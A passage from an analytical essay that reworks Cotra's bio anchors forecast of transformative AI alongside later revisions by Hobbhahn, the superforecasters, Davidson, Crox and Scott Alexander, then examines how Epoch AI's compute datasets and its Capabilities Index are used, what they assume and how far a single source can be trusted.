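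Cotra's reasons did not include measurements of faster algorithmic progress. Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image classifiers only came out that December. She did expect future research to speed up as companies invested more and AI took over some of the work, but she hadn't corrected her estimate of the existing trend.

She corrected only one affordability input, the starting price of computation, raising her estimate of FLOP per dollar a little over ninefold. At the growth rates in the worked example, this change brings the date forward by less than three years. Much of the rest of her update came from lowering the training requirement, for which she had arguments but no direct measurement.

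The Chinchilla scaling law, by contrast, raised Cotra's estimate of the compute needed, because it called for more data per parameter and she had fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain. One reader found this strange, since developers could still train models the old way, and finding a more efficient way shouldn't make transformative AI harder to reach. That objection assumes that the forecast sets a target level of performance rather than a target model size.

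### Hobbhahn's smaller model

Later in 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, the Epoch AI founder who co-wrote the GPU study, published his own version in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He changed the affordability trends, the size of the transformative model and the weights on the anchors.

| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess | Hobbhahn's aggressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
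| Halving time of compute requirements | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 1 to 1.3 years |
| Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | 2.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.5 years |
| Model's computing power, relative to the brain's | 10x | 0.3x | 0.1x |
| Combined weight of the genome and evolution anchors | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| Median | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 |

Hobbhahn's hardware forecast was slightly slower than Cotra's, so the earlier date came from his other changes. His smaller estimate of the model's size mattered more than his revised trends. In a neural-network anchor, a model 32 times smaller also needs fewer data points, which cuts the training requirement about 500-fold. In the worked example, that change alone moves the date from 2038 to 2031. His slower hardware and faster algorithms alone move it to 2034.

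He also gave a personal median of 2041, which allowed for wars, pandemics and other disruptions missing from the model. By December 2023 he had moved to 2030 or earlier for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. He said he was unsure how quickly it would affect the economy.

### The tournament's inputs

The superforecasters' answers in the 2022 tournament imply a much later date. Hadshar entered their median answers into Cotra's spreadsheet and kept Cotra's distribution for training requirements, which the tournament hadn't asked about. Between June and October, 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each relevant question.

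| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Epoch AI's measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8e18 in 2025 | 7e17 in 2024 | 4.2e18 for the best-value GPU |
| Halving time of the price | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.5 years |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $40 million for GPT-4, released in 2023 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 0.8 years |
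| Halving time of compute requirements | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | 0.7 years |

The superforecasters' inputs moved the median to about 2090. Their most optimistic plausible values gave about 2065, and their most pessimistic gave a date after 2100. Hadshar attributed most of the difference from Cotra's forecast to slower growth in spending and a slower fall in prices, with spending mattering most. Many forecasters estimated the current cost of a large training run and multiplied it by a modest factor, whereas Cotra asked how much a company could afford if it expected to build transformative AI.

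The superforecasters' faster algorithmic progress probably helped so little because Cotra limits how far algorithms can improve. With the superforecasters' values, the worked example reaches 1e33 FLOP in 2047 if algorithms keep improving indefinitely. If algorithmic progress stops after three orders of magnitude, in the middle of Cotra's range of limits, the date becomes 2066. Algorithms reach that limit in 2036, and the remaining increase has to come from spending and price-performance, which grow slowly.

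By the time Hadshar published the comparison, GPT-4 had already cost more than the superforecasters expected any training run to cost by the end of 2024. Hadshar also judged that both forecasts of FLOP per dollar were wrong and that Cotra's was certain to prove closer. This second judgement is less clear, because the figure of 4.2e18 is for whichever GPU offers the most computation for its price, which favours gaming cards. The $30,000 H100 discussed earlier delivers 8.3e17 FLOP per dollar, close to the superforecasters' 7e17.

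The superforecasters underestimated the size of the largest training run, and Cotra overestimated it. The superforecasters' cost and price figures imply a run of 2.5e25 FLOP at the end of 2024, little more than GPT-4 used almost two years earlier. Cotra's figures imply a run of 3.8e27 FLOP in 2025, about eight times as much as Grok 4 used.

Hadshar warned that the 2090 median wasn't the superforecasters' own view. With their inputs, the model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when they forecast this directly in the tournament, their median was 3.75%.

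### Crox's review of Davidson's model

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model. It estimates what share of tasks AI could do at each level of effective compute and accounts for AI speeding up the research that improves chips and algorithms. Its original version put full automation of the economy at around 2040.

John Crox updated Davidson's model in 2025. He estimated from Epoch AI's data that effective compute was growing about 12x a year, compared with about 2.5x in Davidson's version. The model calculates algorithmic progress from the growth of research inputs, so Crox had to set it indirectly. Davidson had assumed that each doubling of inputs produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. To make efficiency grow 3x a year, Crox made the inputs grow 2.4x a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3.

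He also lowered the training requirement. Judging partly by tests of AI systems on research engineering, he guessed that the systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He put those systems at about 1e27 FLOP of effective compute, with 2022 as the base year. Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% automation would take six orders of magnitude more effective compute. These estimates reduced the requirement for full automation from 1e36 FLOP to 2e32.

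| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox summarised his result as around 2030, after considering scenarios with slower growth in spending and different levels of current automation.

In a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander used Crox's review to explain what had gone wrong with Cotra's forecast. He wrote that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox recalculates it with Epoch AI's numbers. But those numbers alone only bring the date forward to late 2034. The 2030 date also depends on the new training requirement, which is based on a guess that a share is 2.5%. Crox acknowledged that the true share could be as low as 0.25% or as high as 15%, and that either would substantially change the forecast.

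### Reconciling the growth rates

Alexander says Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, when it actually grew 10.7x. The 10.7x figure combines annual growth of 3.6x in training compute with 3.0x in algorithmic efficiency. The forecast for effective compute matches the measured growth in training compute alone only by coincidence.

The forecast of 3.6x a year is faster than the 2.35x or so that Cotra's inputs give for the years after 2025. The burst of spending she expected before 2025 probably explains the difference. Alexander puts her assumed rate of algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, so training compute would have to grow about 2.8x a year. Under her assumptions about hardware prices, that would require spending to grow 2.1x a year. She assumed spending would grow 4x a year until 2025 and 1.4x a year afterwards, which averages 2.1x a year from 2020 to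 2033.

The measured 3.6x a year for training compute is also lower than some of Epoch AI's own figures. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives 4.8x a year for frontier models since 2020. Alexander's figure is the product of growth in spending, FLOP per dollar and the length of training runs. If FLOP per dollar grows 1.35x a year and run length 1.4x, spending needs to grow only 1.9x to reach a total of 3.6x. The 2024 cost study found that the purchase price of the hardware grew 2.5x a year, and using that rate for spending would raise the total to 4.7x.

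Part of the reason may be that Alexander's figure is partly a forecast. He says Crox used projections of companies' plans as well as past data, and Crox expected compute growth to slow to 2.5x a year by about 2030. The period and models chosen also affect the figures, as they do throughout Epoch AI's work on compute. Epoch AI also leaves utilization out of its breakdown of compute growth because it has estimates for only 22 models, among which utilization rose 1.1x a year.

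Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude. The number of years needed to cross it is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to cross twelve | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.35x (Cotra after 2025) | 0.37 | 32.3 | 2052 |
| 3.6x (Alexander's figure for Cotra) | 0.56 | 21.6 | 2042 |
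| 10.7x (Alexander's measured figure) | 1.03 | 11.7 | 2032 |
| 14.4x (4.8x from compute, 3.0x from algorithms) | 1.16 | 10.4 | 2030 |

At 3.6x a year, the gap closes about a decade before Cotra's median, so Alexander's comparison understates how much slower her later trends were. The first row matches her median only by chance, because it leaves out the early burst of spending and the limits on later growth that she assumed.

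### Whether one parameter ruined the forecast

Alexander concludes that Cotra was close on spending and hardware, and that most of the error in her forecast came from her estimate of algorithmic progress. He argues that correcting that estimate alone would have brought her forecast very close to current expectations. Changing the inputs to the worked example one at a time would test this.

| Change | Date of reaching 1e33 FLOP |
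|---|---|
| None | 2038 |
| Algorithms improve 3.0x a year from 2020 | 2029 |
| Training compute grows 3.6x a year after 2025 | 2032 |
| Grok 4 replaces the $1 billion run as the starting point | 2041 |
| All three | 2029 |

Algorithmic progress makes the largest difference, as Alexander says. Faster growth in compute also moves the date by about six years on its own, but it barely affects the combined result because Cotra started from a run eight times larger than Grok 4, and the two errors roughly cancel. Alexander also says Cotra ignored the length of training runs, but her formula covers it indirectly through their cost.

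The date of 2029 also assumes that algorithms can keep improving indefinitely. If their total improvement is limited to three orders of magnitude, efficiency growing 3.0x a year reaches that limit in 2026, and changing only the rate of algorithmic progress gives 2034 instead of 2029. Fully correcting the forecast therefore also requires changing the limit, which nobody has measured.

Better data would not necessarily have led Cotra to use 3.0x either. If she had lengthened the halving time from the 2024 study of language models as she lengthened the earlier ones, the worked example would reach 1e33 FLOP between 2032 and 2035. Alexander blames her error on the choice of AlexNet's accuracy, which is an easy level to match, but Erdil and Besiroglu's results for a similar level show that this can't be the whole explanation.

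Changing the training requirement could have moved the result just as much. A commenter on the tournament comparison reported a median of about 2030 after replacing only Cotra's requirements distribution. Two very different corrections therefore lead to the same date, so readers can't tell from the date alone which one was needed.

Measured growth makes the choice of requirement less important. Crossing the gap between the short- and long-horizon anchors takes 19 years at Cotra's rate but only about seven at 10.7x a year, as long as that growth continues.

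A critic on LessWrong objected that some recent progress came from letting AI systems reason for longer before they answer, a factor Cotra's formula doesn't include. Alexander considers this too small to explain an error measured in orders of magnitude. Another commenter defended Cotra, arguing that this extra computation soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how much of it companies can use.

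### Respectable dates and current opinion

One reader of Alexander's post explained the late date differently, and suggested that if Cotra had started with faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the result reasonable. The reader was accusing her of the motivated reasoning that affects most people, not of deception, and pointed out that her 2022 update had moved in the same direction as opinion around her. Cotra had said that the update came more from thinking and conversation than from events.

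Alexander replied that looking into the report had made him less suspicious. Cotra had found only one suitable study of algorithmic progress in machine learning, so she had little choice of data, and he thought even a more generous reading of that study would have given a date that was much too late. She had more choice than this suggests, because with the study's 16-month halving time, which she lengthened, the worked example would reach 1e33 FLOP in 2033 or 2034 instead of 2038. The reader also noted that her 2022 update contained about five changes that shortened her timelines, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. She could easily have obtained another date, but this doesn't show that she chose her inputs to avoid one.

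Cotra had openly discussed the pressures on her forecast. She wrote that a large revision would make people doubt her earlier judgement, which gave her a reason to change her mind slowly. But most people around her expected transformative AI soon, and over the previous two years she had heard constant criticism that her timelines were too long and very little that they were too short.

The corrected forecast has a similar problem. Alexander writes that 2030 "matches the current vibes", but this agreement isn't evidence that the model works. Many people who expect AGI around 2030 are looking at the same trends in compute and algorithms that Crox entered. Crox also set the training requirement using his own impression of what AI could already do. We should therefore expect some agreement even if the model is wrong about how compute leads to transformative AI.

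## How the datasets came to be used without the model

In 2022 Epoch described itself as a research group forecasting the development of transformative AI. Its figures now go to public data sites, government departments and investment firms, which can use them without accepting any forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

### Who uses the figures

Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run global trends, takes its figures on AI training from Epoch AI. Its chart *Notable AI models* uses Epoch AI's database of more than 3,700 models. It shows those that Epoch AI considers notable, for instance because they improved on the state of the art, had over a million monthly users or cost over a million dollars to train.

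For this chart, Our World in Data downloaded the database on 26 November 2026 and coloured each model by whether its developer had reported the training compute or Epoch AI had estimated it. Readers can see from the colour that GPT-4's 2e25 FLOP is an estimate, but they have to go to Epoch AI's own database and documentation to learn that the estimate is graded "Speculative" and how large an error that grade allows. A second Our World in Data chart, *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems*, has only a general note that the estimates carry "some uncertainty".

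Stanford's AI Index, a yearly compilation of data on AI, worked with Epoch AI on a report about the cost of developing AI, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. The Index also repeated Epoch's 2022 forecast that high-quality text would run out in 2024, after Epoch had dropped that forecast. The 2024 date came from a guess about what share of high-quality text was papers, books and code.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written for governments, gives the same range for algorithmic progress as Epoch AI's analysis of how long training runs can last, though this doesn't prove that one came from the other.

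Epoch AI also lists the EU AI Office and Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as clients. Regulators need to know about training compute because some legal requirements apply only to models trained with more than a certain number of FLOP. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 1e25 FLOP.

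If the compute used in every developer's largest training run grows 5x a year, a developer whose run is 25 times smaller than the leader's will cross a fixed compute threshold two years after the leader does. A rule that covers one company at first can therefore soon cover many. Epoch AI says it might publish an estimate of how many developers a threshold would affect and point out that regulators would have to raise the threshold to keep that number small, but it wouldn't recommend raising the threshold.

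Epoch AI's estimates are less useful for deciding whether a particular model is above a compute threshold. If it puts a model at 2e25 FLOP and grades the estimate "Confident", the true figure could be from about 7e24 to 6e25. Regulators can ask the developer, but outsiders usually have to rely on the estimate.

### Why the data outlasted the model

People can check and correct the data piece by piece, but they can't correct Cotra's training requirement in the same way. When Epoch raised its estimate of usable text thirtyfold, for example, it could point to the experiments that had changed its mind.

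The data are also useful to people who reject the anchors. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about the brain can still use a measurement of how fast GPUs are getting cheaper. Epoch AI makes this easy by publishing the data as files that anyone can download and reuse with credit.

Most of the questions people now use the data to answer don't concern the date Cotra forecast. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body for the electricity industry, worked with Epoch AI on how much energy AI training will need. Sequoia Capital Global Equities, an investment firm, commissioned research on trends in reinforcement learning. In Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

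### Forecasts without the brain

Later forecasters kept the idea that growth in compute drives progress but mostly dropped the comparison with the brain. The compute forecast published with the AI 2027 scenario in 2025 started from chip production and estimated how much of it the leading companies would control. It projected that the world's AI computing power would grow about 2.25x a year until the end of 2027. Epoch AI's chip sales data show growth of 2.6x in the year to mid-2026, so the projection was slightly low for that year. The central assumption of Cotra's forecast could not be checked against data in this way.

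The same team's AI Futures model extrapolates METR's time horizons against effective compute. It still requires estimates of how fast training compute and algorithmic efficiency are growing, so better measurements of either improve the forecast.

The clearest later use of Cotra's structure is GATE, Epoch AI's 2025 model of how AI automation could affect the economy. In GATE, spending, better chips and better algorithms raise effective compute, which lets AI automate a growing share of tasks until it can do all of them. Spending depends on the returns investors expect, whereas Cotra entered it as a trend. But the user still has to specify how much effective compute full automation would take, which is as much a guess as Cotra's training requirement was.

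### From training runs to chips and data centres

Cotra's formula required only a few trends, but Epoch AI now maintains more than a dozen datasets. Many of the new ones cover physical equipment and company finances. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving granted $2.74 million for one of them, a public tracker of AI data centres.

| Dataset | What it covers | A recent finding |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Shipments by the main chip designers | Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments |
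| Chip owners | Which companies hold the world's AI chips | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024 |
| Chip imports | The countries where AI chips end up | About 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China |
| Data centres | Power, location and construction dates, from satellite images and permits | Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee |

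The import figures come from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Other datasets cover the revenue, funding and staff of AI companies, the memory and packaging that go into chips, and how often people use AI.

These series are also estimates. For example, the figures for how much compute each leading developer uses have 90% intervals. A company's total compute is only a loose guide to the size of its next training run.

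### The Epoch Capabilities Index

These datasets all track the inputs to AI. Epoch AI measures capabilities by combining benchmark scores into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark is useful for only one to three years before the best models get nearly everything right, so the ECI links old benchmarks to new ones using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

Epoch AI set the index's scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025, so only the differences between models' values are meaningful. How a difference translates into test scores depends on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, one of which separates models much more sharply.

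| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at an ECI of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at an ECI of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The best models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. The rate depends slightly on how it is measured. The rise from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 works out to almost 15 points a year.

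At 5 points per doubling, a gain of 14 points a year would double the time horizon every 4.3 months. This is close to the recent pace of about four months, but the match isn't independent evidence, because the conversion came from comparing the same two measures.

AI companies have also adopted the method. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online reference note, Anthropic used its own version, with internal and public benchmarks, when it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview for its safety policy.

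### The change to a Bayesian method

In November 2026 Epoch AI changed how it calculates the index. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, gives two reasons: the new uncertainty estimates are better justified, and the method allows direct comparisons between models.

Two models from July 2026 show why this helps. Under the old method, Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 (90% interval 158.9 to 164.7) and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 (158.7 to 164.4). The intervals overlap almost completely, but a reader can't tell from this how likely it is that Opus 5 is better, because some errors affect both scores in the same direction. For example, if a benchmark both models took is harder than Epoch AI thinks, both scores are too low and the gap between them may hardly change.

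The Bayesian method starts by treating a very wide range of capabilities and difficulties as equally plausible. It then finds which combinations fit the benchmark scores and draws thousands of them at random. Each draw contains a capability value for every model, so the probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of draws in which it has the higher value. If Opus 5 had the higher value in 2,400 of 4,000 draws, that probability would be 60%. A model's published score is its average across the draws, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

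Epoch AI uses only benchmark scores in this calculation. It assumes nothing about how capability relates to compute, release date or developer, so researchers can compare the index with training compute without circular reasoning. It includes a model only if the model has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how capable a model is.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 fix the scale, so they have no intervals. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

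Epoch AI's change of method makes scores harder to compare over time. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon a score of 166 in *The Epoch Brief*. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. The method changed between the two announcements, so some of the eight-point difference may come from the new method rather than from capability.

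### What the index assumes

The scale also has a more basic problem that better intervals don't solve. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the size of a point on the ECI depends on the assumptions of the statistical model, much as it does in an IQ test. Going from 115 to 130 in IQ isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Epoch AI designed the ECI so that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but qualifies this with "in theory".

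The post also questions the faster progress since 2024, which appears in both the ECI and METR's time horizons. People write benchmarks with current models in mind, and developers then improve their models on the tasks in those benchmarks. If this affects both measures, their agreement may not confirm the acceleration. Scoring each model only on benchmarks older than it would test for this. A slower trend on those benchmarks would suggest that part of the acceleration came from the choice of tests.

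The benchmarks vary in quality. In October 2026 Epoch AI published verdicts on four of them, judging one sound and three flawed. It also warns that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which would make some models look more capable than they are.

A single number can also hide large differences between skills. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an outside project that rebuilt the index, splits it into four skills and places groups of people on the same scales. It finds that models have passed every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, while experts still lead in "fluid intelligence". But the four-part version is less stable. Four of its ten runs reached a different solution, which moved the dates when AI would overtake people by a few months to years.

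### The risks of relying on one source

In a 2025 essay on Epoch's mission, Sevilla compared the organisation with Our World in Data, the AI Index and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. He concluded that, as far as he knew, no other organisation occupied the same niche. This makes it hard to check Epoch's figures against an independent source. A reader who finds the same growth rate on Our World in Data, in the AI Index and on Epoch AI's site may think that three sources agree, when all three numbers could come from the same dataset.

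Publishing the data lets outsiders look for mistakes and recalculate the trends, but they can't easily check an estimate based on incomplete reports about an undisclosed training run. Epoch AI replies that without its work, most information about AI would stay with a few people in the industry, and everyone else would have a limited and delayed view. That is a good reason for Epoch AI to collect the data, and for somebody else to collect them separately.

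Epoch AI's clients include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, whose models it ranks, and investment firms such as Bridgewater, which can profit from knowing where AI is going. Google DeepMind funded the research behind the ECI and took part in it, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, though Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the index itself as an independent product. The calculation ignores who made a model, which gives some protection against bias, but Epoch AI still chooses the benchmarks, including FrontierMath, which OpenAI commissioned.

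Epoch AI seeks editorial control and discloses its sponsors. It also prefers projects with public results, though it sometimes makes exceptions for sensitive government work. These rules do more to protect its findings from client influence than its choice of topics. Sevilla wrote that partnerships help Epoch identify which projects are more urgent, so clients have some influence over what it measures.

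Epoch AI owns shares in AI and semiconductor companies. It argues that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most, presumably when AI is growing quickly. The shares also give it a financial interest in the growth it measures.

Another worry is that the data encourage the race they describe. When the founders announced Epoch in 2022, a commenter pointed out that *The Economist* had shown their work under the title "The blessings of scale", and warned that such analyses could get people excited about building larger models. Epoch AI now says it is neutral on whether AI progress is good. It accepts that its projects may speed up or slow down development, and chooses them for what they add to public understanding.

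### What the inputs leave out

Even perfect data on compute would not show what AI can do. The training compute of frontier language models has grown at a steady rate of roughly 5x a year since 2020. Over part of that time, progress on the ECI more than doubled in speed, and nobody could have predicted this from the compute series.

High scores may not translate into useful work either. In October 2026 Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models couldn't yet automate the organisation. In November it reported a test in which neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the ECI, met the standard it expects of an employee.

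In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a broader version of this argument using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the AI 2027 scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messier.

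Four months is a short period, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, which has not published figures in the same detail. Employees may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold down the success rate. But his comparison tests the link between benchmark scores and real work, which can't be tested using training compute or the ECI.
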